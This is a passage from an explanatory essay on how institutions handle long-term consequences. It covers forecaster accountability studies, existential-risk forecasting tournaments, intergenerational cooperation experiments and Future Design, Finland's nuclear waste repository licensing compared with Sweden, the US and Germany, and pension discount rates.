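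| Reasoning | 0.330 | 10.6% |

Individual forecasters held accountable for their accuracy and those held accountable for their reasoning did about equally well on the early questions. The accuracy group did better on later ones, which suggests that its members were learning what worked. Individuals in the hybrid group, who were accountable for both, did about as well as the accuracy group throughout.

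When readers changed their forecasts after seeing an explanation, they became more accurate 85% of the time, whichever group had written it. But forecasters who answered for their reasoning were more likely to persuade readers to change. The hybrid group gave up little accuracy and wrote explanations that other people could use, which is the argument for combining the two approaches. If many people will work on a project in turn, usable explanations may be worth a small loss of accuracy.

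Chang and colleagues also compared forecasters held accountable for accuracy with forecasters who had no accountability. Those without accountability scored much worse, at 0.411 against 0.282. This result is harder to interpret because, as the researchers concede, the groups were not well matched. The forecasters without accountability also received no feedback, which may explain some of the gap.

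Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a better process score might also have narrowed the gap between reasoning and accuracy. The tournament was an unusually good place to learn from results, because forecasters had many questions with clear answers, and those held accountable for accuracy received scores about three times a month.

### When the score comes too late

An engineer who predicts that a canister will stay sealed until 2126 will never see the prediction's Brier score, so a promise to calculate it then gives the engineer no feedback and no reason to take more care.

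One substitute is to ask about an earlier event that bears on the distant question. Suppose a geologist thinks there is a 10% chance that canisters will leak within a thousand years, and a corrosion test will finish in 2030. The geologist gives the test a 20% chance of a bad result, which would raise the estimate of a leak to 30%, while a good result would lower it to 5%. These numbers are consistent, since 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. In 2030 a scorer can grade the 20%, but nobody can grade the 30% or the 5%, because they are still judgements about the next thousand years.

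Such questions are still useful for finding out why people disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views on whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning one that threatens humanity's survival or future. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance at 20%. The sceptics, mainly generalists with strong forecasting records, put it at 0.12%. The two groups looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. Committing to these questions in advance makes it harder for either side to explain away an unwelcome result.

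The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a larger project held in 2022, shows how little short-run scores can settle. About half of its 169 participants were specialists, and half were "superforecasters" with excellent records on short-run questions. They made forecasts on subjects including nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament's four stages rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

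By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, on topics such as renewable energy, bioweapons and AI benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists had been about equally accurate overall. The short-run record therefore gives no reason to prefer one group's long-range estimates to the other's. A clear win would have justified trusting one group somewhat more, but three years of good forecasts are weak evidence of skill at forecasting a century ahead.

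Another substitute is to score people against the estimates of other skilled forecasters, which are available immediately. If these forecasters work separately and cannot agree on a number beforehand, the truth is a natural target for them all. But forecasters who share a mistake will all score well for repeating it. The method also rewards people for guessing what their audience thinks, which is how Tetlock and colleagues' participants came to shift their views towards those of the listener they expected.

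When forecasters are scored on how closely they agree with a group, the choice of group can determine what they report. In the dispute over AI, a forecaster compared with the worried specialists would score best by reporting about 20%, and one compared with the sceptics by reporting about 0.12%. A government that needs such an estimate would learn more from both figures and the reasons for each than from a score that rewards agreement with either group.

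## Will people give up money for those who come later?

People who hold back for the sake of later generations make a sacrifice for strangers who can never repay them, unlike a banker who turns down a bad loan to protect his own money. Researchers have recreated this kind of sacrifice on a small scale, using successive groups of paid volunteers as the generations.

### A pool that refills or runs dry

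Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014), in *Cooperating with the future*, called their version the Intergenerational Goods Game. It has four rules:

1. Five players share a pool of 100 units, and each can take between 0 and 20.
2. If they take 50 units or fewer in total, the pool refills to 100 for the next group of five.
3. If they take more than 50, the pool stays empty and every later group gets nothing.
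4. After each group there is an 80% chance that another one follows. Otherwise the game ends.

Players keep what they take, whatever later groups do, so a selfish player takes 20. The pool lasts if each player takes 10, so restraint costs a player half of the $1 maximum bonus. The players were Americans recruited online, and they had to pass a quiz on the rules.

The groups get more in total if each one limits what it takes. A game lasts five groups on average, so if every group takes 50 units, the expected total is 250. If the first group takes everything, the total is 100.

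Hauser and colleagues started 20 pools under each of three ways of deciding. Under individual choice, all five players took what they liked. Under a binding vote, each player proposed an amount and everyone received the median, the middle proposal by size. Under a partly binding vote, three players received the median of their proposals, while the other two took what they liked.

| How the group decided | First groups that left a full pool | All groups that left a full pool |
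|---|---|---|
| Individual choice | 20% | 6% |
| Partly binding vote | 70% | 32% |
| Binding vote | 100% | 100% |

Under individual choice, no pool was still full by the fourth group. The binding vote remained fairly effective even when restraint became less attractive. Under the vote, 89% of groups still left a full pool when the chance of another group fell to 60%, and 71% did when the limit fell to 30 units, which made an equal share only 6 units.

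### A generous majority and a greedy few

A minority of players caused the collapse under individual choice. About 68% took 10 units or fewer, although they were anonymous and had nothing to gain from the next group's success. This counts against the idea that people take care only when they will bear the consequences, at least when taking care costs 50 cents.

The trouble is that a few people can empty the pool. Suppose that every player takes either 10 or 20 units, and that each has a 68% chance of taking 10. Under individual choice, the pool survives only if all five hold back:

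0.68⁵ ≈ 15%

Under a binding vote, three are enough, because the median is then 10:

0.68⁵ + 5 × 0.68⁴ × 0.32 + 10 × 0.68³ × 0.32² ≈ 81%

Even with an 81% chance per group, only about 35% of pools would survive five groups in a row. But the vote also changed what people wanted to do, and the share of players who proposed 10 or fewer rose to 88%. By the same calculation, each group would then have a 99% chance of leaving a full pool, and five groups in a row would have a 93% chance.

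Hauser and colleagues attribute this change to "conditional cooperators", people who are willing to hold back if others do too. When everyone chooses individually, such a person may fear giving up 50 cents for nothing because somebody else will empty the pool anyway. A binding vote prevents this because nobody in the group can take more than anyone else.

The partly binding vote removes that reassurance. If the three voters settle on 10 each, the other two can take only 20 between them before the pool collapses, and one greedy player can take all 20. Hauser and colleagues compare this rule to the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty that bound only some countries.

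### When nobody knows the limit

The limits of real resources are seldom known. Fishing crews may not know how small a stock can get before it stops recovering, and climate scientists can give only a range for many tipping points, beyond which a change becomes abrupt and often irreversible. Earlier experiments, in which players' restraint benefited their own group, had mostly found that this kind of uncertainty makes people less cooperative.

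*Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous* (Balmford, Marino and Hauser, 2023) repeated the game with 415 players and a limit of 40 units. Some groups knew the exact limit, and others knew only that it lay between 30 and 50. Without a vote, 17% of groups that inherited a full pool passed on a full one when they knew the limit, and 23% did when they knew only the range. With a binding vote, the figures were 88% and 85%.

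The experiment had only ten pools under each set of rules, so the results could have depended heavily on which players happened to be grouped together. To check this, the researchers used a computer to regroup the players' actual choices at random many times. They also applied the median rule to choices people had made without a vote, to separate the rule's direct effect on the result from its effect on how people behaved.

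| Choices used in the simulation | Full pools left, limit known | Full pools left, limit uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Made without a vote, added up | 19% | 8% |
| Made without a vote, median applied to everyone | 33% | 56% |
| Made by people who knew they were voting | 90% | 78% |

When players knew the limit, most of the improvement came from people asking for less once they knew the vote would bind everyone. When the limit was uncertain, their choices varied more, and most of the improvement came from the median rule, which disregards extreme choices. In these simulations, uncertainty made outcomes somewhat worse even with a vote, but removing the vote did far more harm.

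### When most voters want the money

A binding vote gives the majority control, so it can protect later groups only if the majority wants to protect them. Katsuki and Hizen (2020), in *Does Voting Solve the Intergenerational Sustainability Dilemma?*, found a setting in which voting did not protect them.

They used a different game, with six groups of three Japanese students. The first group votes between option A, which pays the group 3,600 yen, and option B, which pays 2,700. If it chooses A, both payments fall by 900 yen for the groups that follow. If it chooses B, the payments stay the same. Each later group's choice has the same effect on the groups after it. Group members split the money equally, so choosing B costs each of them 300 yen, or a little under $3.

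In the first group's position, only a third of votes went to B. At that rate, B would win about a quarter of the time in groups of three randomly drawn voters. Katsuki and Hizen combined 72 students' votes into millions of simulated sequences. Across all six positions, the simulated groups chose B only 9% of the time, and in more than half of the sequences every group chose A.

Katsuki and Hizen also tried giving students an extra vote to cast on behalf of later groups. The share of groups choosing B rose to 17% when all three members received an extra vote, and to 15% when only one did. Nothing obliged students to use the extra vote as intended, and many did not. In earlier experiments that Katsuki and Hizen describe, some people with a single vote switched to the selfish option when somebody else received an extra one.

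The two games differ in several ways that could explain the contrast:

- **Damage:** In Hauser and colleagues' game, taking too much leaves every later group with nothing. In the Japanese game, choosing A once costs each later group 900 yen, which is easier to excuse.
- **Choices:** The American players could propose any amount up to 20, and the limit suggested an obvious fair share. The Japanese students had to choose between two options, with no clear line between enough and too much.
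- **History:** Players in the American game made a decision only if every earlier group had left them a full pool. The Japanese students also had to say what they would do after earlier groups had been selfish, which may have made them less generous.
- **People:** One experiment used American online workers and the other used students at a single Japanese university.

The cost of restraint probably does not explain the difference, because the first Japanese group gave up a quarter of its possible earnings by choosing B, while the American players gave up half. The severity of the damage seems the most plausible cause, but nobody has tested this by changing the severity alone. Katsuki and Hizen compared voting rules with one another, so their results do not show that voting is worse than individual choice.

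### A negotiator for the next group

Future Design is a Japanese approach in which some or all of the people making a decision speak as members of a future generation. In *Negotiating with the future*, Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016) tested it with the same two options, but let the three members of each group talk before deciding.

In 35 groups, one member drew a card with the symbol α. This person had instructions to negotiate for the benefit of the groups that would come next, and to tell the other two members about the role. The negotiator still received a share of the group's money, and so had the same financial reason as the others to prefer A. Another 25 groups had no negotiator.

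The sustainable option, B, won in 60% of the groups with a negotiator and 28% of those without. The recorded discussions suggest how this happened. Groups with a negotiator talked for almost six minutes on average, compared with three and a half for the others. Just before the decision, 54% of ordinary members in groups with a negotiator favoured B, compared with 28% of members in groups without one. About 30% of the negotiators ended up favouring A, contrary to their role.

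The negotiator also made the group's choice depend less on who its members were. A questionnaire identified "prosocial" participants, who prefer to share money equally. Without a negotiator, only all-prosocial groups ever chose B. With one, the number of prosocial members made no clear difference.

A negotiator who speaks for later groups therefore seems to achieve more than an extra vote cast on their behalf. Someone can cast a proxy vote selfishly in private, but a negotiator has to argue in front of the other members, who have to answer. The comparison is loose because the two experiments also collected decisions differently. The ordinary members may also have gone along with the negotiator out of politeness, or because they expected later groups to have negotiators too.

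The method does not work everywhere. In *Future design*, Saijo (2025) reviews a decade of such studies, many of them his own. In Dhaka, Bangladesh, about 30% of groups chose B with or without a negotiator. Researchers then asked all participants to imagine they were in the next group and say what they would want the current group to do. They then chose again as themselves, with a majority vote settling any disagreement. Under this procedure, more than 80% of groups chose B.

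In Nepal, the share of sustainable choices rose from 64% to 85% when participants had to leave their reasons for later groups to read. This extends process accountability to future groups. Saijo helped develop Future Design and was one of Kamijo's co-authors, so tests by researchers less invested in the method would be valuable.

### Water officials in the year 2050

Japanese towns have begun to use Future Design for real planning. Water supply is a natural subject because many pipes laid during the post-war boom are now due for replacement, while a shrinking population buys less water, leaving less money to pay for the work.

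In *Policy design and decision criteria for sustainable water supply*, Hara, Ikenaga and colleagues (2025) studied 15 employees of the water bureau in Suita, a city of about 370,000 near Osaka. The employees met five times in August and September 2022. They first drew up proposals for the period after 2030 from their present-day perspective. At the second meeting, they assessed decisions the bureau had made about 30 years earlier. For the remaining meetings, they imagined living in 2050 at their present age and advised the bureau of 2022. They had to describe 2050 in the present tense, and a facilitator corrected anyone who slipped into making predictions.

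Their advice became more urgent. One group first proposed regional cooperation, staff training and better publicity, but when it spoke as if from 2050, its top priority was faster earthquake-proofing. Another first wanted figures on population decline and the savings from new technology. It later asked for a clear plan for worn-out pipes, citing an earthquake it imagined having lived through in 2035.

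The officials also gave more weight to cost-effectiveness and customer service, and less to a safe and stable water supply. Hara and colleagues link this to the officials' vision of 2050, in which many households would produce or recycle their own water. If that vision is wrong, people in 2050 will still need the safe public supply that the officials representing them considered less important.

The study cannot show how much of the change came from speaking as future people. The same 15 employees did everything in the same order, so the later proposals also benefited from hours of extra discussion and from the review of past decisions. No comparison group spent five meetings planning in the usual way. The officials did consider new alternatives, which is one mark of a serious decision, but the exercise did not require them to raise a water bill or cut another budget.

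### Easier than real politics

The sums in all these games were small. Hauser and colleagues point out that people in other games are about as generous online as in laboratories where the stakes are roughly ten times higher. But even the laboratory stakes are far smaller than what a household might pay in higher taxes or pension contributions.

The people who benefited were also unusually close to the people deciding. Kamijo and colleagues' groups took turns in a single session, and an experimenter wrote each decision on a whiteboard that the waiting groups could see. Students had a small personal stake in the choice, because anyone who chose A might have to face the people who lost money. People who will live near a waste store in a thousand years cannot put that pressure on anyone today.

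The games also left out much of what makes long-term policy difficult. No company paid for a campaign to empty the pool, and the experimenters enforced every vote. Balmford and colleagues acknowledge that many democracies have made little progress on climate change. They also cite an experiment by Milinski and others in which cooperation fell when elected representatives made the decisions, as they do in most democracies.

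Evidence from actual policy is thin. Hauser and colleagues found that more democratic countries tend to score better on an index of sustainable energy policy, but they note that this is only a correlation. The most concrete case is Yahaba, a town in northern Japan that began using Future Design in 2015. According to Saijo, residents who had spoken as if they were living in 2060 later proposed an increase in their own water rates, which the town then introduced. They agreed to pay more for the sake of later residents. But Yahaba might have raised its rates anyway, since ageing pipes and falling revenue have led many Japanese utilities to consider increases.

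## Why did Finland get a nuclear waste repository licensed while others stalled?

Finland's programme for burying its spent nuclear fuel is a far larger test of care for the distant future than Yahaba's water rates. Successive governments kept to a plan from 1983 until they licensed the repository in October 2026, and two power companies paid for it, although nobody involved will live to learn whether it keeps the waste contained. The United States and Germany have been looking for about as long and still have no site for their own spent fuel.

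### What Finland will bury

Spent fuel is uranium that has been used in a reactor and is now hot and intensely radioactive. Operators cool it in pools for 20 to 50 years, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Posiva repository clears safety review*. Posiva, a company owned by Finland's two nuclear operators, will then dry the fuel and seal it in iron canisters with a copper shell about five centimetres thick. It will lower the canisters into holes about 430 metres down in the bedrock of Olkiluoto, an island in the municipality of Eurajoki on the west coast. Bentonite, a clay that swells when wet, will surround each canister, and more clay will fill the tunnels.

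The copper keeps water away from the fuel. The clay slows the flow of water to the copper and cushions the canister if the rock shifts slightly. The rock, which eNCA puts at 1.9 billion years old, keeps the waste away from people and slows anything that escapes. The repository has room for 6,500 tonnes of uranium in about 3,300 canisters.

Nobody can test such a store for 100,000 years, so Posiva had to write a "safety case". This is a body of evidence and calculations about what might go wrong, such as a faulty weld, an earthquake or the weight of an ice sheet, and how much radiation would then reach people. Finnish rules require that, for at least the first several thousand years, even the most exposed people receive less than 0.1 millisievert a year, a small fraction of what Finns receive from natural sources. For later periods the rules limit how much radioactive material escapes, because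 nobody can predict where people will live or what they will eat.

### From a timetable to a licence

Finland's first reactors started up in the late 1970s. In 1983 the government told the industry to find a repository site by the end of 2000 and planned to open the repository in 2020. One of the two operators still had an easier option, because it had been sending spent fuel from its Loviisa power plant to the Soviet Union since 1981. Parliament ended this with a 1994 law that banned exports of nuclear waste starting in 1996, so both operators then needed a repository in Finland.

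A review of geological data found more than a hundred potentially suitable sites, according to Finnish Energy's industry brochure *Safely in the ancient bedrock* (2023). Researchers narrowed the list to four and studied each in detail. All four were geologically suitable, so the choice depended on local acceptance and economics, according to *Finland*, a country profile by PNNL, an American national laboratory. The host municipality could veto the project.

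Finland also requires a "decision in principle", in which the government and Parliament rule on whether a nuclear project is good for society as a whole before the company spends heavily on it. Posiva's *Selecting the Site* gives the votes on Olkiluoto.

| Date | Step | Who had to agree |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Choice of site | Eurajoki's council, by 20 votes to 7 |
| December 2000 | Decision in principle | Government |
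| May 2001 | Ratification of that decision | Parliament, by 159 votes to 3 |
| November 2015 | Construction licence | Government, after a favourable opinion from the regulator |
| August 2026 | Safety assessment for operation | Regulator |
| October 2026 | Operating licence | Government |
| Still to come | Start of disposal | Regulator |

Finland's nuclear regulator, the Radiation and Nuclear Safety Authority (STUK), took much longer than planned to review Posiva's application for an operating licence. Posiva applied on 30 December 2021 for a licence starting in March 2024. The ministry asked for STUK's opinion by the end of 2023, then extended the deadline three times. STUK delivered the opinion on 4 August 2026.

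Much of the delay came from Posiva's unfinished paperwork. In December 2024 STUK complained that Posiva "has not completed the materials necessary" for a safety assessment, according to World Nuclear News' *Licensing of Finnish repository further delayed*. In 2025 STUK was still waiting for most of the test-run reports on systems that matter for safety. It had also placed Posiva's organisation under enhanced supervision the previous autumn, according to World Nuclear News' *Finnish regulator on track for repository decision by year-end*.

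There were technical problems too. Posiva had changed the clay it planned to use, and STUK wanted evidence that the new clay would work. World Nuclear News' *Further delay in Finnish repository licence review* reports that STUK had also found uncertainties in the safety case whose effects on long-term safety "still need to be analysed". Posiva's annual report for 2025 described all this as "small delays".

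In August 2026 STUK concluded that the repository met the legal safety requirements, but it asked Posiva to update the safety case and bring forward the next periodic assessment. The government granted the licence on 22 October. Posiva has ten years to give STUK a new safety assessment and an updated case for long-term safety, according to World Nuclear News.

Posiva is still not allowed to bury any fuel until it finishes its commissioning tests and STUK inspects the facility and approves the start. In August, Posiva hoped to be ready by the end of 2026. It gave no starting date when it received the licence, and there was still none a week later, according to *World's First Permanent Nuclear Waste Site Wins License in Finland* (Zaremba, 2026).

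Later governments will also have to make decisions about the store. The licence expires at the end of 2070, and Posiva plans to bury at most 60 canisters a year, so it cannot fill the store by then. Demokraatti's *Posivalle vihreää valoa* (2026) reports that the environment minister, Sari Multala, said the licence covers only the four oldest of Finland's five reactors, and that Posiva could apply later to add waste from the fifth. Posiva currently plans to close the store in the 2120s, and responsibility for the fuel will then pass to the state.

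The repository's opening date has slipped slowly. Nuclear Engineering International's *Finland approves world's first waste site* reported in 2001 that the date was still 2020, as it had been in 1983. By 2015 Posiva expected to start in 2023, according to World Nuclear News' *Licence granted for Finnish used fuel repository*. A delay of six or seven years on a 43-year-old timetable is a good record for a large public project, especially one for nuclear waste.

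### Costs and refusals that arrive early

Finnish law uses a protected fund, a local veto and a series of mandatory checkpoints to make the long-term problem of nuclear waste expensive or awkward for people who are still in their jobs.

The money goes into a fund that the law reserves for one future purpose. Each year the ministry estimates the cost of dealing with all the waste produced so far and dismantling the reactors. The power companies must cover that sum with payments into the State Nuclear Waste Management Fund, which holds more than €2 billion, and give the state security for any shortfall. The state would therefore still have the money if a company went bankrupt.

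The estimate uses today's prices and no discount rate. If sealing some of the tunnels will cost €100 million in 80 years, the companies have to cover the full amount, rather than the €9.4 million or so it would come to if discounted at 3% a year.

One weakness of the fund is that for decades the companies could borrow back up to three quarters of their money if they provided security, so its protection depended partly on the quality of that security. Officials recently considered lowering the minimum share of the fund invested in government bonds from 20% to 15% but rejected the idea as too risky, according to Eduskunta's *Valiokunnan mietintö TaVM 21/2026 vp* (2026), a Finnish parliamentary committee report.

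The veto meant that Posiva had to persuade people who would live beside the store and could stop it at once. It did this partly by agreeing to rent an old manor house from Eurajoki for its offices and to lend the municipality money for a new home for the elderly. Critics can reasonably call this buying consent. But Posiva still had to pay a price the neighbours accepted, which it could have avoided if the state had imposed the site. The veto's main limit is that it belonged to the neighbours in 2000 and gave no vote to the people who will live on the same coast in a thousand years and carry whatever risk remains.

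The compulsory stops, known as hold points, are stages at which a project must halt until a separate body approves the next step. The government could not license the store without a favourable opinion from STUK. STUK's staff were not responsible for keeping power bills down or promoting the repository, and they could wait if a report was missing. STUK and its outside experts have spent more than 250 person-years on the project since 2000, or about ten people working full-time, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The government also required further work from Posiva in the construction licence, including an analysis of whether later generations could retrieve the fuel, according to a press release reproduced in *Posiva receives a construction licence for a spent nuclear fuel disposal facility* (Kearney, 2015).

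Hold points probably become less effective as a project goes on. By the time STUK gave its opinion in 2026, Posiva had built a facility estimated to cost $1.16 billion, and STUK had been supervising the work for 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues' experiments suggest that people who have already taken a position tend to look for reasons why they were right. Refusing outright in 2026 would have been extremely hard. But STUK publicly let three deadlines pass because the evidence was incomplete, and a regulator that only wanted to finish would have had little reason to do that.

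### Sweden and the copper dispute

Sweden plans to use the same kind of canister, clay and rock as Finland. SKB, the Swedish operators' waste company, developed the design, and Posiva adopted it. SKB left two northern municipalities, Storuman and Malå, after their voters rejected further investigations in 1995 and 1997. It then studied two municipalities that already had nuclear plants, chose Forsmark in the municipality of Östhammar in 2009, and applied in 2011 to bury 12,000 tonnes of spent fuel there.

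On the same day in January 2018, Sweden's radiation safety regulator advised the government to approve the repository, and the Land and Environment Court in Nacka advised against it unless SKB could show that the canisters would last. The court was worried that the copper might corrode in oxygen-free water, that sulphide in the groundwater might cause pits or cracks, and that hydrogen might make the metal brittle. It also wanted to know whether radiation from the fuel would make the damage worse.

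The dispute over oxygen-free water goes back to 1986, when Gunnar Hultquist, a corrosion scientist at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, reported that copper in such water gave off hydrogen. Copper can react with water to form an oxide and hydrogen:

2 Cu + H₂O → Cu₂O + H₂

Standard chemistry predicts that this reaction stops almost immediately, once it has produced a tiny amount of hydrogen. Hultquist and his colleagues measured far more hydrogen than that and argued that the copper would therefore keep corroding. SKB paid a group at Uppsala University to repeat the work under very clean conditions. The group found no lasting corrosion of this kind and suggested that the hydrogen came from other sources, such as the steel equipment and the copper itself. Most corrosion specialists now agree with the Uppsala group, though the fact that SKB paid for the work did not help to convince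 the critics.

Sulphide is a more widely accepted threat. Bacteria can produce it underground, and it undoubtedly corrodes copper. The disagreement is about how much of it will get through the clay, and whether it will eat away the metal evenly. A shell 50 millimetres thick would last 100,000 years if it lost an average of half a thousandth of a millimetre a year:

50 mm / 100,000 years = 0.0005 mm a year

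SKB expects much slower corrosion. But a deep pit could break through the copper long before the average loss reached 50 millimetres, so the average alone cannot show how long the copper will last.

Some evidence came from SKB's underground laboratory, where researchers buried heated copper tubes in bentonite in 1999 and dug up two of the test packages in 2019. Corrosion at half a thousandth of a millimetre a year would remove only a hundredth of a millimetre in 20 years. Oxygen trapped during the burial also corrodes copper until it runs out, so a small loss could be either a harmless early effect or the start of a lasting one. SKB blamed the trapped oxygen. Environmental groups thought the tubes had corroded too much for that, and pointed to pits in the metal. The regulator reviewed the results in 2021 and accepted SKB's explanation.

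Östhammar's council had already voted 38 to 7 for the repository when the government approved it in January 2022. The court issued the environmental permit in October 2024, and SKB began groundwork in January 2025. SKB expects to bury the first fuel in the 2030s. The court's earlier objections had forced SKB to produce more evidence, but some scientists still disagreed when the government gave its approval.

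Finland's canisters depend on the same copper and have raised the same doubts. Indux's *Finland buried nuclear waste in copper canisters 430 meters down* (2026) calls the Finnish design a "bet". That is fair if the word also applies to leaving the fuel in pools and surface stores, which people would have to guard and repair for longer than any state has existed. The Finnish licence is good evidence that the people who granted it decided with care, but it does not yet show that the store will be safe in the long term. Even a successful first century of operation would tell us little about the next thousand centuries.

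### One site and no alternative

The American plan of 1982 looked at least as serious on paper. Congress required the federal government to start collecting spent fuel by 31 January 1998, and charged power companies a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity to pay for it. The Department of Energy was to compare several sites and eventually build two repositories, so that no region would have to take all the waste.

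Comparing possible sites soon became politically difficult. The Department of Energy dropped the search for an eastern site in 1986, and in December 1987 Congress ordered it to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada, a state with no nuclear power plants. Nevada had the right to object, but Congress overruled its objection in 2002. The state kept fighting the project in court and in Washington. The department applied for a construction licence in 2008. In 2010, when a Nevadan led the Senate, President Obama's administration tried to withdraw the application, and Congress then stopped funding the project.

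In 2015 the nuclear regulator's staff finished their safety review and found that the plan met most of the requirements. It fell short mainly because the department did not control the necessary land and water rights. The United States now has about 90,000 tonnes of spent fuel at power plants and other sites, but is not developing a site to store it permanently.

The US Nuclear Waste Fund contains more than $40 billion, far more than the Finnish fund. But Congress has to approve spending from it each year, under the same budget limits as other programmes, so the money is much less protected than the fund's name suggests. In 2013 a court ordered the Department of Energy to stop charging the fee that finances the fund while the department had no plan for a repository.

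Power companies sued the government for missing the deadline to collect their fuel and have received more than $10 billion in damages. That money comes from a general taxpayer-funded account, not from the Department of Energy's budget. Neither the officials who missed the deadline nor the politicians who blocked the site had to give anything up, so the penalty did little to change their behaviour.

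Between 1967 and 1978 a state-funded German research centre placed about 126,000 drums of low- and intermediate-level waste in Asse II, an old salt mine in Lower Saxony. Officially this was largely research, and for decades the mine came under mining law instead of the stricter nuclear rules. Salt water has been leaking in since 1988, at about 12 cubic metres a day for much of that time. A new operator took over in 2009, and in 2013 the German parliament ordered it to remove the drums. The operator planned to start in 2033, at a cost of billions of euros. Asse had no real hold point, since nobody independent had to approve a long-term safety case before the drums went in.

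In 1977 Germany chose a salt dome at Gorleben for its spent fuel, without publicly comparing it with other sites. Protests followed for more than 40 years. The authorities spent over €1.5 billion exploring the dome before Parliament restarted the search in 2013, this time considering the whole country. In 2020 the company running the search excluded Gorleben on geological grounds. The law set a target of 2031 for choosing a new site, but by 2022 the company thought 2046 was the earliest realistic date. Germany was still looking when Finland granted its licence (Wolff, *Erstes Endlager*, 2026; ntv, *Finnische Regierung genehmigt weltweit erstes Atommüll-Endlager*, 2026).

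Germany has a large fund too. In 2017 its power companies paid about €24 billion to the state, which in return took over responsibility for storing and burying the waste. The companies therefore no longer lose anything if the search for a repository site takes another 50 years.

| Country | Spent fuel to bury | Who has to build the store | Could the host refuse? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
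| Finland | 6,500 tonnes | Operators' own company | Yes | Licensed, not yet in use |
| Sweden | 12,000 tonnes | Operators' own company | Yes, in practice | Under construction |
| United States | About 90,000 tonnes | Federal government | Congress could overrule it | No active site |
| Germany | About 10,000 tonnes | Federal government | No | Searching for a site |

### Rock, trust, ownership or a nuclear town?

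Finland's success may have had little to do with funds and vetoes. Four countries are too few to show which of the possible causes mattered, but some other cases help.

Geology is the weakest of the rival explanations. Finland's old, stable bedrock made a repository possible, and having four suitable sites made it easier to respect a veto. But the rock has cracks that carry water, so the Nordic design relies heavily on copper and clay. American reviewers did not reject Yucca Mountain because of its rock. Germany has salt, clay and granite to choose from, and its problem was that it spent decades on Gorleben before comparing it properly with other sites.

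Trust in the state may be part of the explanation. Finns trust their public institutions more than most Europeans do, and Posiva's chief executive, Ilkka Poikolainen, named "the stability of the society" as one of the conditions for the licence, according to World Nuclear News. But trust in the state can't be the whole explanation, because Sweden is also a high-trust country, and Storuman and Malå refused SKB there while Östhammar later accepted. The process may also create some of the trust. A town that knows it can refuse has less reason to fear being tricked, and people have more reason to believe a regulator's approval when it has previously sent back incomplete papers.

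Differences in who must bury the waste fit the outcomes in the four countries. In Finland and Sweden the companies that produced the waste are responsible, while in the United States and Germany the government is. The Finnish companies also had something to gain quickly, since a credible plan for the waste must have made a new reactor easier to defend. TVO, the operator at Olkiluoto and one of Posiva's two owners, applied to build one in November 2000, a month before the government's decision in principle on the repository. *Modern Power Systems* reported a suspicion at the time that the two were linked, but noted that the decision covered only waste from existing plants. Parliament approved the new reactor in May 2002 by only 107 votes to 92, according to World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Finland*. It also ratified an expansion of the repository that year, as *The second repository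 for disposal* (2014) records.

This counts in favour of a modest version of the skin-in-the-game thesis. The companies would not bear the consequences if the canisters failed in 100,000 years, but their business would suffer if the waste had nowhere to go. That gave them a reason to want a repository soon but no reason to make it safe, so it mattered that STUK could refuse. Parliament's vote for the repository in 2001 was almost unanimous, so many members who supported it must have opposed the new reactor a year later. Its approval therefore did not depend on enthusiasm for nuclear power.

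The last rival explanation is that Eurajoki already depended on nuclear power. The reactors had provided jobs and tax revenue for 20 years, and the spent fuel was already stored in pools nearby. In surveys taken before the site was chosen, support was clearly higher in the two candidate municipalities with reactors than in the two without. Östhammar fits the same pattern. Nevada and Gorleben had no nuclear power plants, so people there had good reason to feel that they were being sent other people's waste.

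This seems to me the strongest rival, but a nuclear town is neither necessary nor sufficient.

Carlsbad, New Mexico, had no reactors. Its leaders sought a deep store for waste from the American weapons programme mainly because the local potash mines were shedding jobs. The store opened in 1999, under the same federal government that failed at Yucca Mountain. In England, the borough with the Sellafield nuclear complex wanted to continue the search for a site in 2013, but Cumbria County Council also had a say and voted to stop it.

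The Cumbrian case also shows that a local veto can lead only to a refusal. Finland and Sweden could continue after refusals because they kept several candidate sites open until late in the process. Congress and the German authorities each committed to one site before its neighbours had agreed, so local resistance left them with no alternative. Large funds did not solve the problem in either country. The most plausible explanation is that Finland's rock and the towns that already hosted nuclear plants made a good outcome possible, and that its procedures kept successive governments and companies from wasting the chance.

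Finland is now changing some of those procedures. Under a new Nuclear Energy Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, the government alone will make the decision in principle on new nuclear projects, and Parliament will receive a report instead of voting to ratify it. The number of detailed requirements in STUK's regulations should fall by 70 to 80%, according to the parliamentary committee. The waste fund will stay largely the same, and a company will still need the host municipality's consent before it can apply for a construction licence. The government hopes to attract small reactors close to cities, so the next councils to vote may represent people who have never lived beside a nuclear plant.

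## Why do some pension funds understate what they owe?

Public pension funds in the United States owe money to people who may still be collecting it in 50 years. The funds are allowed to discount that debt at the return they hope to earn on their investments. A higher hoped-for return makes the debt look smaller and reduces what the government has to pay in. Finland, by contrast, makes its power companies cover the full estimated cost of burying their nuclear waste, with no discount for bills due decades from now.

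### What a pension promise costs today

In a defined-benefit pension, the employer promises an income for life that does not depend on how the pension's investments perform. A typical formula multiplies years of service by final salary and a fixed percentage. Under a 2% formula, a teacher who retires after 30 years with a final salary of $60,000 receives 30 × 2% × $60,000, or $36,000 a year.

Actuaries calculate a pension fund's liability by estimating what the fund will pay in each future year, allowing for pay rises and how long members will live. They discount each payment to its value today and add up the results. The funded ratio is the fund's assets divided by its liability. A fund with a ratio of 100% has enough money if all the assumptions hold.

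The discount rate usually matters most. A payment of 100 due in 20 years has these values today at 7% and at 4%:

100 / 1.07²⁰ ≈ 26

100 / 1.04²⁰ ≈ 46

A pension fund owes the pensioner 100 whichever discount rate its board uses, but a board that uses 7% asks the government to set aside little more than half as much as it would at a lower rate.

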